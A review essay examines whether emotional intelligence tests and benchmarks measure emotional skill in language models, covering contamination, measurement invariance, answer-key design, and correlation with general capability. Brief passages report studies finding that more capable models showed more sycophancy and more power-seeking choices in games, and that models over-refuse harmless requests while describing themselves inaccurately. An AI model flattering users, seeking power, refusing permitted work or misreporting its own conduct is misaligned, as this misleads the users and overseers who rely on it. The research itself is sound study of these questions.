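How researchers ask the questions can matter as much as which model they ask. Croissant, Frister and colleagues (2024), in *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents*, gave the STEU to GPT-3.5 in three ways. When the model saw each question separately, along with one worked example, it answered 24 of the 42 correctly (57%). When it could also see its earlier questions and answers, it got 31 (74%). When the worked example described what the character would probably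 feel before giving the answer, the model got 35 (83%). The first score is slightly below the average for Australian students, and the other two are far above it.

Irrelevant information can also lower a score. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models the STEU with and without a description of the user, like the notes a chatbot keeps about its customers. The descriptions had nothing to do with the characters in the questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 91% to 80% when the description was of a well-off, well-connected user, and to 77% when it was of a disadvantaged one. Llama 3.2 90B fell from 85% to 65% and 62% in the same two conditions. Some smaller models were unaffected or improved, but the effect was statistically significant in 11 of the 15.

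Schlegel and colleagues suggest that chatbots have an advantage over people because a person's emotional skill varies with mood and fatigue, while a model can perform at its best in every interaction. The models in their experiment were consistent from one run to the next, but every run used the same instructions. Real users' messages vary, and a paragraph about someone's job and family can disrupt a model's performance.

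### Had the models seen the answers?

The items of the STEM, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends are publicly available in the journals' online supplements, so the models may have been trained on them, a problem known as contamination. Schlegel and colleagues do not discuss this as an explanation for the models' scores, but their figures give some evidence against it. The items in the GECo's regulation part are under copyright, which makes them less likely to have been in the training data. If the models had been reciting published answers, they should have done worse on this part than on the STEM and the STEU. But after a standard correction for guessing, they scored 72% on it, 71% on the STEM and 73% on the STEU. Before that correction, the models also missed about a fifth of the answers, which would be unlikely if they had memorised an answer key.

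Better evidence comes from a test whose key is unpublished, so memorised answers can't explain the results. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reports scores on twelve awkward situations in teamwork. Test-takers pick the best and the worst of four actions, and the key is based on ratings by 109 experts. Scores can run from −24 to 24. The comparison group was 276 applicants for pilot training, who tend to do better on such tests than the general population, and they averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Copilot 17.5 and the assistant from you.com 16.8. ChatGPT (14.5) and Gemini (13.9) scored about the same as the applicants. The test measures social judgment rather than EI, but the skills are close.

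Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024), in *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, tried to avoid contamination by using the Russian version of the MSCEIT, because GPT-4 was trained on much less Russian than English. This is a weaker safeguard, since a model may apply what it learned from English text. On the test's IQ-style scale, where 100 is average, GPT-4 scored 117 to 128 for understanding emotions, 103 to 110 for managing them and 85 to 88 for using them. The low score for using emotions is less informative than it seems, because that branch barely works as a measure even in people. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) also finds that models' skills are uneven across perceiving emotions, reasoning about them and interacting.

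Rewording published items is a common check for contamination, but it detects only word-for-word memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a sign of such memory: models' accuracy on a well-known test of general knowledge drops when the wording changes. A model that has absorbed the same material from many sources will also pass the reworded version, so detecting that kind of exposure takes new questions. It is less worrying for EI tests, because psychologists also learn appraisal theory legitimately by reading about it. Memorising that the answer to the Alfonso question is "relief" would invalidate a score, but having read many accounts of people whose bad bosses left is closer to knowing the subject.

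### Tests written by ChatGPT

In the second part of their study, Schlegel and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT-4 could write such tests. After it had taken each test, they gave it the correct answers to the items it had missed, then asked it to write new items with an answer key, adjusting the prompt until the format was right. A separate group of 434 people compared the new situations with the old ones. They judged 12% of the new ones to be quite similar to an original, usually because both involved the same kind of situation, such as a nervous speaker or an untidy housemate. So ChatGPT-4 had not simply paraphrased the original items. The 467 adults then took the original and new versions without knowing that a chatbot had written any of them.

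| Test | Score on original | Score on ChatGPT's version | Consistency of original | Consistency of ChatGPT's version | Correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, short form | 69% | 93% | .48 | .58 | .35 |
| STEU, short form | 63% | 62% | .41 | .11 | .42 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68% | 47% | .57 | .43 | .27 |
| GECo, regulation | 54% | 65% | .76 | .94 | .74 |
| GECo, management | 54% | 49% | .49 | .43 | .42 |
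| All five | 62% | 63% | | | .46 |

The abstract reports "statistically equivalent test difficulty", which is true of the bottom row but not of most of the rows above. ChatGPT's STEM was 24 points easier than the original and its GEMOK-Blends 21 points harder, and these differences largely cancelled out. A STEM on which nearly everyone scores above 85% is of little use for telling people apart. Only the STEU's two versions were about equally difficult, and the new version's consistency was .11, so doing well on one item barely predicted doing well on another.

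Difficulty was also the only property that passed the test of equivalence. Clarity, realism, variety, consistency and correlations with other tests failed it, although the average differences were small. In AlphaGalileo's press release *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, Schlegel nonetheless called the new tests "as reliable, clear and realistic" as the originals. The article itself concludes more cautiously that ChatGPT-4 can supply a first pool of items but can't replace the trials that weed out bad ones.

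In a blog post, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the researchers say that solving and writing such tests "reflects a high level of conceptual understanding". The results for GEMOK-Blends make that doubtful. ChatGPT-4 solved 80% of the original items, but on several of the items it wrote, only a few people chose the answer it had marked as correct. Either those items were very hard or its key was wrong, and there is no way to know which without experts to check the key. The other five models had never seen the new items, so testing them on these items would have been a good, easy check for contamination, but the article reports no such scores.

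### Does the same score mean the same thing?

An undergraduate's score on the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU) supports a few guesses about other things, such as grades. An equal score from ChatGPT supports such guesses only if the test measures the same thing in language models as in people, a property called measurement invariance.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out what this requires. In a simple model, the answer to item *i* is

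X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the test-taker's true level of the quality, λ_i (the loading) is how strongly that quality affects answers to the item, α_i is a baseline and ε_i is noise. Measurement invariance holds if test-takers with the same ξ give the same spread of answers whichever group they belong to. The baselines, loadings and noise must therefore match across groups. If they don't, two equal scores can reflect different levels of the quality, or one of them may not reflect the quality at all.

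Their worked example is a personality item meant to measure openness, on which people rate whether they are someone who "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on openness was .60, so openness accounted for 36% of the variation in answers (.60 squared). When the researchers gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was .25, so openness accounted for about 6%, and the answers depended almost as much on neuroticism (.24).

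The example treats a hundred runs of one model as a hundred individuals, a weakness Sühr and colleagues partly concede. The runs differ only through randomness in how the model picks its words, so there may have been little real variation for openness to explain. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the questionnaire's items, and the researchers had to leave those out. But when researchers created variety by having a model play different characters, the items still failed to work as they do in people.

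Other questionnaires fail more crudely, because language models tend to agree with opposite statements. Many contain pairs such as "I am outgoing" and "I am reserved", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) cites correlations between such opposed scales of −.69 to −.82 in people and +.61 to +.81 in models. Habits of answering, such as agreeing with both statements, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in models' responses and 9% to 16% in people's.

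In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality to see whether the scores predict behaviour. Rewording the items made little difference to most models, but reversing the order of the answer options did. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. The scores correlated with each other much as they do in people, which on its own would suggest that the tests are valid. But when the researchers had the models write reference letters, recommend neighbourhoods to home-seekers and give advice, the scores hardly predicted what the models did, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled women's reference letters with praise for their warmth. Training probably teaches models to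 reject openly sexist statements without changing how they write letters.

These failures carry over only partly to ability EI. All of these questionnaires ask test-takers for opinions or descriptions of themselves, so a model can produce a human-looking profile by accident. Sühr and colleagues note that a model giving the same answer throughout can score close to the human average. Ability EI tests have correct answers, and no such trick would produce the models' 81% on them. The best example is the management part of the GECo. Always choosing the nicest-sounding option there would score about 20%, but the models scored 75%, so they must have been responding to the details of each situation.

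Researchers can check ability tests for invariance more directly by looking at which items each group finds hard. Under the simplest item response model, if the items work the same way in people and language models, and the language models are abler, then they should do at least as well as people on every item, and both groups should find the same items hardest. Schlegel and colleagues found a correlation of .46 between item difficulty for people and for language models, which they take as a sign that the two may use the cues in the text in similar ways. The correlation shows some similarity, but difficulty for people explains only about a fifth of the variation in difficulty for language models. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since the language models answer many items correctly every time and those items can't be ranked by difficulty.

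Mittelstädt and colleagues also found a correlation of .46, and their results for individual items help explain it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer, nearly always answered 20 of the 24 items correctly, including the three that people found hardest. It missed the other four in all ten runs, although between 59% and 69% of the applicants got each of them right. On one of these four, none of the five chatbots ever gave the experts' answer. This pattern looks more like a different way of judging the situations, which usually leads to the same answer, than like a very able person's slips on easy items.

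When models agree with each other on an answer that differs from the experts' key, they may share a blind spot, or the experts may have been wrong about that item. The score alone isn't enough to determine which. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study in which people rated models' "wrong" answers to the STEU and found some of them reasonable.

Another concern, raised in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), is that a model may get the right answer through statistical patterns in text instead of the psychological process that a test presupposes. Vzorin and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking GPT-4 to explain 25 of its answers. Of the 19 correct answers, five came with explanations that two psychologists classed as meaningless. This suggests little more than that the explanations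 are unreliable, because people also often know that a friend is hurt without being able to say how they know.

Some researchers reply that strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* points out that the surveys used to compare values across countries don't meet the standard even among people. This is a fair defence of rough comparisons, but it gives less support to the claim that a model has more emotional intelligence than a person. If a questionnaire can't be trusted to compare two nations exactly, there is even less reason to trust it to compare people with software.

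### Usable knowledge, and tests made for models

If a chatbot can work out that Alfonso feels relief, and can do the same in hundreds of new cases, it has knowledge that people can use, whatever produces the answers. Someone who wants to know why a friend is upset doesn't need those answers to fit a psychologist's factor model. Schlegel and colleagues mostly word their conclusions this way, writing that models' responses are "consistent with accurate knowledge" about emotions. This claim doesn't depend on measurement invariance, because it treats the test as a sample of questions and is only about whether the model can answer questions of that kind. Invariance matters when someone uses the score to predict something else, such as how kindly the model will treat a grieving user.

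Cultural differences limit even the modest claim. The tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and cultures differ on what counts as a good way to handle an angry boss. Fang and colleagues asked nine people to look for items whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's background, and dropped any item that at least two of them flagged. This removed nine of the 42 items in the STEU and nine of the 44 in the STEM. The models' 78% on these tests therefore partly reflects agreement with one culture's conventions.

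Sühr and colleagues conclude, more radically, that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop tests specific to it. They compare current practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but consider comparisons with people less reliable because a lead on one task may not hold on the next. They would base the new tests on the ways models actually differ from one another, which may have no human counterpart.

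The comparison with a pulse suits personality better than knowledge. A robot has no heart, but a model that correctly answers new questions about emotions does have something for the test to measure. "Stop" is too strong for ability tests, because new items, varied prompts and the same instructions for people and models would remove most of the faults described above.

Tests made for models also have problems. Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a population, but it is unclear what the population of language models is. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. It is also unsettled whether a model counts as one individual or as many, since it can play many characters. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes that developers of these tests check whether scores stay consistent across rewordings, languages, settings and model updates,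 and treat any profile as provisional.

Researchers can change a model's training and see which scores change, which they can't do with people. Fang and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on 500 examples that taught it to disregard irrelevant facts about the user. The examples came from a general set of questions, not one specifically about emotions, yet the model's score on the STEU with user descriptions rose from 53% to 64%. The STEU evidently measures, in part, that model's ability to ignore distractions.

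Even a test built for language models may not match how they behave. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put each question to 25 models 30 times. The answers were highly consistent and formed five clear clusters. Contreras then had 151 people rate the same models' replies to ordinary requests. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated .09 with these ratings. The raters agreed most about how cautious each model was, but the correlation for caution was −.14. Because the models were describing themselves, the questions are closer to trait EI than to ability EI. But a new ability test would also need to be checked against what a model does when someone who is upset writes to it.

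## What do the fixed-answer benchmarks written for models measure?

Since 2023, researchers have also written emotional intelligence tests for language models. In the early designs, a model reads a short scene and rates or picks emotions, and a program compares its answers with a fixed key. Such tests are cheap to run and need no judge. But someone has to decide which answers are correct, and the scores may reflect little besides a model's general capability.

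Three of these designs are well known. *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU). *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) kept SECEU's task of rating emotions but changed the scenes, the answer key and the scoring. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used multiple choice and added questions about what to do or say.

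| Benchmark | Questions | Who wrote the scenes | Who set the key | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECEU | 40 | The researchers | 541 students, by averaging their answers | Splits ten points among four emotions |
| EQ-Bench | 60 | GPT-4 | Paech | Rates four emotions from 0 to 10 |
| EmoBench, understanding | 200 | The researchers, with GPT-4's examples as inspiration | The researchers | Chooses an emotion and its cause |
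| EmoBench, application | 200 | The same | Four annotators from the team | Chooses the most effective action or reply |

### The crowd's key

In one SECEU item, a model aeroplane crashes a minute after take-off, and its maker then finds a part that she could improve. Test-takers split ten points among four emotions she might feel. The students' average was 3.56 for expectant, 3.09 for excited, 1.78 for joyful and 1.57 for frustrated, and that average is the key. The score for an item is the distance between the test-taker's answer *a* and the key *k*, so lower is better:

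d = √[(a₁ − k₁)² + (a₂ − k₂)² + (a₃ − k₃)² + (a₄ − k₄)²]

Wang and colleagues averaged the distances over the 40 items and converted the result to an IQ-style scale, with the students' mean at 100. GPT-4 scored 117, better than 89% of the students. But Curie and Babbage, two weak early OpenAI models, scored 102 and 100. They could complete the test only with extra prompting, such as worked examples, and the researchers reported each model's best result.

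Babbage's score more likely reflects how the answer key was made than an understanding of emotions equal to the average student's. The key is an average of many people's answers, which tends to lie near the middle, while the individual answers scatter around it. A test-taker who ignored the story and gave every emotion 2.5 points would be 1.69 from the key on the aeroplane item and 1.12 on the other item printed in the article, about a woman with an incurable tumour. The average student's distance was 2.79 over the whole test and at least 2.19 on every item, so this test-taker would beat the average student on both items. If the other 38 items were similar, the test-taker would score about 125, well above GPT-4.

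A test-taker with a definite view scores worse. One who thinks the aeroplane's maker is mostly expectant and somewhat frustrated, and answers 6, 1, 0 and 3, gives an answer 3.94 from the key. The SECEU therefore rewards caution as well as understanding. This caution may help explain the test's high internal consistency of .94, since people who spread their points evenly on one item probably do so on the next.

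In tests for people, consensus scoring penalises those who notice what others miss. In the SECEU, it also inflates the scores of models that detect nothing. Paech suspected that using a crowd's answers as the key had lowered the top of the scale towards the human average. Paech also saw a problem with requiring the points to add up to ten, because a language model writes its numbers one after another, so the first ratings limit what is left for the last.

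### The author's key

EQ-Bench relies on the judgment of one person, Paech, rather than a crowd. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues and was told to make each one a scene of conflict or tension, because its stories otherwise lacked nuance and resolved predictably. For each dialogue, Paech picked four emotions, usually a mix of clearly wrong ones, obvious ones and ones that required careful reading.

In one dialogue, Cecilia tells Brandon, a critic, that his words can shatter lives, and he replies that art is not for the faint-hearted. The model rates how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon feels at the end. Suppose it answers 6, 0, 7 and 7. These add up to 20, so the program halves them to make them add up to 10, as the key does, and then sums the differences:

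| Emotion | Rating | After normalising | Key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offended | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Empathetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident | 7 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dismissive | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

The score is 10 − 4 = 6 out of 10. Paech subtracts from 10 so that random answers average about zero over the whole test. Rating all four emotions equally works on the SECEU but earns only 2 on this question. The final score, out of 100, comes from the average over all questions the model answered in a readable form. Models also criticise and revise their first ratings, and the benchmark counts whichever complete set scores better.

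Normalising the ratings discards absolute intensity. Ratings of 6, 0, 7 and 7 earn the same score as 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5, and a model that rates every emotion 1 does as well as one that rates every emotion 10. Paech did this deliberately, because people use such scales differently, as doctors find when patients rate their pain. But intensity matters in practice, because a friend who is slightly anxious about an exam and one who is panicking may have the same mixture of feelings and need quite different replies.

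An EQ-Bench score measures agreement with Paech's answers. In the example, half of the lost points depend on whether Brandon is barely or somewhat offended, and a sensible reader could defend either. Paech may be more perceptive than the average student behind a crowd's key, but a model more perceptive than Paech would lose points for it. Paech acknowledges that the test can measure understanding only up to the level of the person who set the answers. No panel of experts checked the key, and no group of people took the test for comparison. Paech mainly defends the test on the grounds that its results look right. GPT-4 came first with 63, while Curie scored 9 on a simplified prompt and Babbage failed to produce enough readable answers. That is evidence that the test separates strong models from weak ones, but an algebra test could do that too, so it doesn't show that EQ-Bench measures emotional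 understanding.

### Riddles and dilemmas

EmoBench's questions on understanding are harder to pass by guessing because the model must choose both the right emotion and the right cause. Random answers score under 3%. GPT-4 scored 60% in English, which is better than it looks, because a model that got the emotion right 77% of the time and, independently, the cause right 77% of the time would score only about 60% (0.77 × 0.77).

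Sabour and colleagues wanted scenes in which familiar patterns give the wrong answer. In one, a teacher gives F as the highest mark, believing that it stands for "Full", and the narrator gets an F on a hard test. The answer key lists pride, but models tended to answer disappointment. This error looks more like a failure to follow an odd premise than a failure to understand pride. A model that could otherwise recognize pride would make the same mistake if it ignored what F means to this teacher.

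The questions on application depend more on taste. When Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games, models chose an apology and a promise to improve, while the researchers preferred a joke in return. Four annotators each divided one point among the options, and their average determined the answer key. They agreed closely, at .85 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the team had rewritten options that seemed equally good until one was clearly worse, and used only situations that all the annotators had experienced, so some of the agreement came from how the questions were selected and edited.

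GPT-4 scored about 76% on the application task in English. Sabour and colleagues also gave 30 questions to each of four groups of twelve people, one group for each combination of task and language. On average the people did better than GPT-4, but the comparison is rough because the groups were so small.

### Newer models

These are early designs, and the models in all three articles date from 2023 or before, so the claim that models trail people on EmoBench is about GPT-4. Today's models are far more capable and would probably do much better on EQ-Bench and EmoBench, though part of the remaining gap on EQ-Bench would be disagreement with Paech. Later versions of EQ-Bench grade conversations instead.

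Newer fixed-answer tests are harder. GPT-5 averaged only 54% in English and 63% in Chinese on the fixed-answer items in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. *EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests models that take in video or sound on 13 tasks drawn from existing datasets, including recognising emotion in speech and song and detecting sarcasm. All but one have fixed answers. Of the 27 models tested, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored highest, with 70.5, followed by GPT-5.2, with 66.5, both well below people. Neither is among the newest models now, and GPT-5.2 was tested without sound.

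One result in EmoBench-M suggests that some emotional skills do not depend only on general capability. On recognising emotion in speech, Qwen2-Audio, a small open model that specialises in sound, scored 71.7%, while Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 72.1% and the lighter Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 59.6%. This is weak evidence, because the recordings are public and Qwen2-Audio may have been trained on them. But in people, too, perceiving emotion is the branch of emotional intelligence most distinct from the others.

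### A correlation of .97

However, Paech found a correlation of .97 between scores on EQ-Bench and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. The two tests therefore share 94% of their variation (.97 squared). The remaining 6% of the variation in EQ-Bench scores includes noise and any emotional skill that does not correlate with general knowledge.

Paech had predicted that EQ-Bench scores would rise with scores on general benchmarks, and listed this agreement among the features the test should have. In people, genes and upbringing can make someone good with feelings and bad at mathematics. Language models mostly share one type of architecture and learn from similar masses of text, so Paech expected their emotional understanding to rise with their general intelligence. EQ-Bench scores also correlated .94 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people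 vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. If Paech is right, EQ-Bench's sixty questions about quarrels take about ten minutes to run and measure much of what a general benchmark measures with 14,000 questions.

A psychometrician would call the same figure a failure of discriminant validity, because EQ-Bench agrees far more with a test of general knowledge than with another test of emotional intelligence. Across the nine models with scores on both, it correlates only about .2 to .3 with the SECEU, which has a similar format and is meant to test the same branch of emotional intelligence, understanding emotions. The low correlation is probably due more to the SECEU, which scores indifferent answers leniently, than to EQ-Bench. Even so, there is no good evidence that EQ-Bench agrees with any other emotional test. Paech proposed giving the same models established human tests to find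 out whether it does.

A correlation can't establish either reading. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated because both grow with age, even though shoe size doesn't measure vocabulary. Emotional understanding and general knowledge may likewise be separate abilities that both grow as developers train larger models on more text. Or EQ-Bench may mostly measure careful reading and general reasoning. The .97 correlation fits either explanation. It does show that, across models this varied, someone who already knows a model's MMLU score learns little from its EQ-Bench score.

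### Very weak and very strong models in one sample

The phrase "across models this varied" matters because a correlation depends on who is in the sample. Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of its general capability and a skill that only that test requires, and that the two special skills are unrelated. If general capability has variance V and each special skill has variance S, the correlation between the tests is

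r = V / (V + S)

Suppose general capability has a standard deviation of 15 points across a sample of models, and the special skill each test measures has a standard deviation of 3. The variances are 225 and 9, so the correlation between two tests' scores is 225/234, or .96. If the sample includes only models of similar capability, so that general capability also has a standard deviation of 3, the correlation falls to 9/18, or .50. The tests are the same and the special skills vary as much as before, but general capability now accounts for only half of the variance in each test's scores.

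Paech's sample was of the first sort. The 16 models with scores on both tests ran from a chatbot with 8 on EQ-Bench and 27 on MMLU, where guessing earns about 25, to GPT-4 with 63 and 86. The six with EQ-Bench scores between 43 and 53 show a much looser relation:

| Model | EQ-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B Chat | 43.8 | 67.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 49.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 49.5 | 70.0 |
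| Synthia 70B | 50.0 | 70.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 51.6 | 63.0 |
| Claude 2 | 52.1 | 78.5 |

Among these six models, EQ-Bench and MMLU scores correlate at .28, so they share 8% of their variance instead of 94%. Llama 2 and Claude 2 differ by half a point on EQ-Bench and by more than fifteen points on MMLU.

The .28 is no more the "true" correlation than the .97. With only six models, the data are compatible with anything from about −.7 to .9. EQ-Bench scores also vary by about 3% between runs, or 1.5 points at a score of 50, so several of the differences in the table could be noise. The right range of models to compare depends on the decision. Nobody needs an emotional benchmark to choose between Curie and GPT-4, but a company choosing a chatbot from the five best models might find one useful. Paech's correlation is little evidence of whether EQ-Bench would help with that choice.

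### Is the overlap peculiar to emotional tests?

Scores on almost any benchmark correlate with general capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used a simple method to check for this. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen general benchmarks and computed the weighted combination that captured the most variation (71%), which they called the capabilities score. They then correlated it with benchmarks that supposedly measured something else. ETHICS, a test of whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, correlated .82 with the capabilities score, while the general benchmarks correlated .68 with one another on average. EQ-Bench's correlation of .97 is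 higher than either figure, although the two studies used different models and different kinds of correlation.

More capable models tended to know more about ethics but behave worse on two tests of what models tend to do. Scores, where higher meant better behaviour, correlated with capability at −.67 on a test of sycophancy (repeating the user's own opinion back) and −.50 on a test of harmful and power-seeking choices in adventure games. Ren and colleagues suggest that knowledge and propensity may differ in this way generally, but warn against assuming so without measuring.

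Working out how Brandon feels depends on knowledge, so we should expect scores on a fixed-answer benchmark to be strongly related to general capability. An emotional test of propensity, such as whether a model comforts a user or flatters him, may not show the same relation.

### Measuring only the phenomenon

In a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, 29 reviewers found that 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but that 48% of those definitions were contested. Only 35% of the articles compared their benchmark with others of similar phenomena. EQ-Bench does well on this comparison, though Paech was looking for agreement with general tests, and a psychologist would also have looked for differences from them.

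The review recommends defining the phenomenon a benchmark measures and stating what the benchmark leaves out. SECEU and EQ-Bench cover only the understanding of emotions, and both papers state this clearly. But both titles use the term "emotional intelligence", and leaderboard readers see only the title.

The review also advises researchers to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", by separately testing any side skill that a question requires. EQ-Bench partly follows this advice for formatting by dropping the requirement that ratings add up to ten and ignoring unreadable answers unless there are too many. None of the three benchmarks follows it for reading and reasoning, which probably account for most of the overlap with MMLU. EmoBench could follow the question about the teacher by asking whether F is a good mark in this class. A model that gets this wrong has misread the story,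 so its answer about pride is weak evidence of how well it understands emotion. Excluding such errors would bring the score closer to a measure of emotional understanding.

### Looking for an emotional factor

A more ambitious remedy is to estimate the abilities behind many benchmarks at once. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from the latent factor model that psychologists use for people:

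x = L f + e

This extends the equation that Sühr and colleagues used for single questionnaire items to several abilities at once. Here x is a list of one model's scores on many tests, f its levels of the abilities, L the loadings and e the noise. The abilities are "latent" because researchers infer them from the pattern of scores. Emotional tests would have a factor of their own if they correlated with one another more than general capability can explain. If two emotional tests each correlate .85 with general capability, that alone would make them correlate .85 × .85 = .7225 with each other. A correlation of about .72 would therefore be no sign of a separate emotional ability. If they correlate .80, the correlation that remains after removing general capability is (.80 − .7225) / (1 − .7225), or about .28, so the two tests have something else in common, which might be emotional understanding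 or merely a shared format.

Kearns made two changes to suit language models. Large models do better at nearly everything, so an ordinary factor analysis may find a "general ability" that is partly a stand-in for size. Kearns therefore let each model's size influence its abilities directly. The second change concerns the shape of progress. Scores usually climb along an S-shaped curve from the guessing rate to 100%, so Kearns straightened the curve by converting each score B, on a test with guessing rate c, to

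log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

On a two-option test, where c is 0.5, a rise from 90% to 95% then counts twice as much as a rise from 70% to 75%.

The data were scores from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, such as logic puzzles, counting objects and spotting sarcasm, none of which tested emotional intelligence. The ordinary analysis found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation and a second that explained 16%. With both changes, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. Nearly all of this shift came from straightening the curve, since the split was 41% and 37% without the information about size. Kearns's method also predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than an earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

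How researchers scale scores on emotional benchmarks can therefore partly explain why a single ability appears to dominate. Paech's correlation of .97 comes from raw scores, so it would be worth recomputing with transformed scores and accounting for model size.

Emotional benchmarks might be worth having even if the statistics show no separate "emotional intelligence" factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that benchmarks of paid professional work formed no factor of their own, but that several factors together predicted held-out scores on such benchmarks modestly better than one general index did. Emotional tests could likewise add enough information to improve a prediction about, say, which model customers will find considerate.

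No one appears to have applied a latent-factor method to a set of EI benchmarks. The closest analysis is in *CompanionBench* (2026), in which a model judge graded 28 chatbots on ten capabilities as companions. Grades for emotional validation correlated .997 with the average of the other nine. That looks even worse than EQ-Bench's .97, but the same judge gave all the grades, and a bias toward a chatbot's replies may have raised its grades on every capability.

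A proper study would need several emotional tests with different formats and answer keys, a set of general tests, and a few hundred models. Most of the models would have to be open, because companies rarely disclose the size of their best systems. Many would also need to be similar in overall strength, because an emotional benchmark would have to distinguish between such models.

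## Do high-scoring models also respond well in conversation?

A model can recognize that someone is hurt and still answer with a list of tips, so researchers have built benchmarks that grade a model's replies. These replies have no answer key and have to be judged, in some benchmarks by another language model. In one benchmark, a language model plays the user and keeps a running score of the user's mood. In another, the people who had the conversations set the standard.

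### Elo ratings from a model judge

The original EQ-Bench asked models to rate fictional characters' emotions, but the third version, released in 2025, uses role-play. The model responds to, say, a partner after a quarrel or a tense colleague, though in some tasks it analyses a transcript instead. Most of Paech's 45 scenarios last three turns, and the other person's messages are written in advance, so a clumsy reply doesn't make the next message angrier. Before replying, the model writes down what it and the other people in the scene are thinking and feeling. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, grades a transcript that includes these notes, so it may give credit for insight that the other person would never see.

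The judge can score each model individually, but those scores don't distinguish the best models well, so the leaderboard relies on comparisons between two models' transcripts of the same scenario. EQ-Bench's website lists eight criteria: empathy, practical use of emotional intelligence, depth of insight, social dexterity, emotional reasoning, validating or challenging the person as appropriate, tailoring the message, and overall emotional intelligence. The site also shows scores for traits such as warmth and moralising, which don't affect the ranking.

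Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the wins and losses into one number per model. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A and B have equal ratings, A's predicted chance of winning, P, is 50%. It rises to 76% if A leads by 200 points and 91% if A leads by 400. After each comparison, A's rating changes by K × (result − P), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. For example, suppose A has 1200 points, B has 1000 and K is 32. About 8 points move from B to A if A wins, and about 24 move from A to B if B wins. Ratings computed this way depend on the order of the comparisons. EQ-Bench's website describes a variant, the Bradley-Terry model, which avoids this dependence by finding the ratings that make all the recorded results most probable.

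An Elo rating shows how often the judge preferred a model's replies to other models' replies, so the top model could still be bad at comforting people. The rating also depends more on how consistently the judge prefers a model than on how strongly. If one model is always very slightly warmer than another, and the judge always picks the warmer reply, their ratings would end up as far apart as if the other model's replies had been insulting. EQ-Bench reduces this problem by giving clear wins more weight than narrow ones, but a small, steady bias in the judge can still produce a large gap.

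Model judges tend to favour longer responses, a well-known bias of this kind. EQ-Bench truncates long responses before comparing two models, but usually not before scoring a model on its own.

### GPT-5 and Kimi-k2

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* tested the same nine models on recognising emotions and on responding to them. Its benchmark, FACET (Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test), has 480 items in English and Chinese. In 300 of them, the model identifies or predicts an emotion, picks the best thing to say or grades a suicide risk. A program checks these answers against an expert key. The other 180 are "dialogues" in which the model writes a single reply to a message from someone in distress. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models tested, compared these replies in pairs to produce Elo-style ratings, which average around 1,050.

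| Model | Fixed answers, English | Replies, English | Fixed answers, Chinese | Replies, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 1041 | 64% | 1088 |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 949 | 63% | 825 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 1079 | 58% | 994 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 50% | 1080 | 54% | 1252 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 1089 | 58% | 975 |
| Kimi-k2 | 47% | 1263 | 52% | 1214 |
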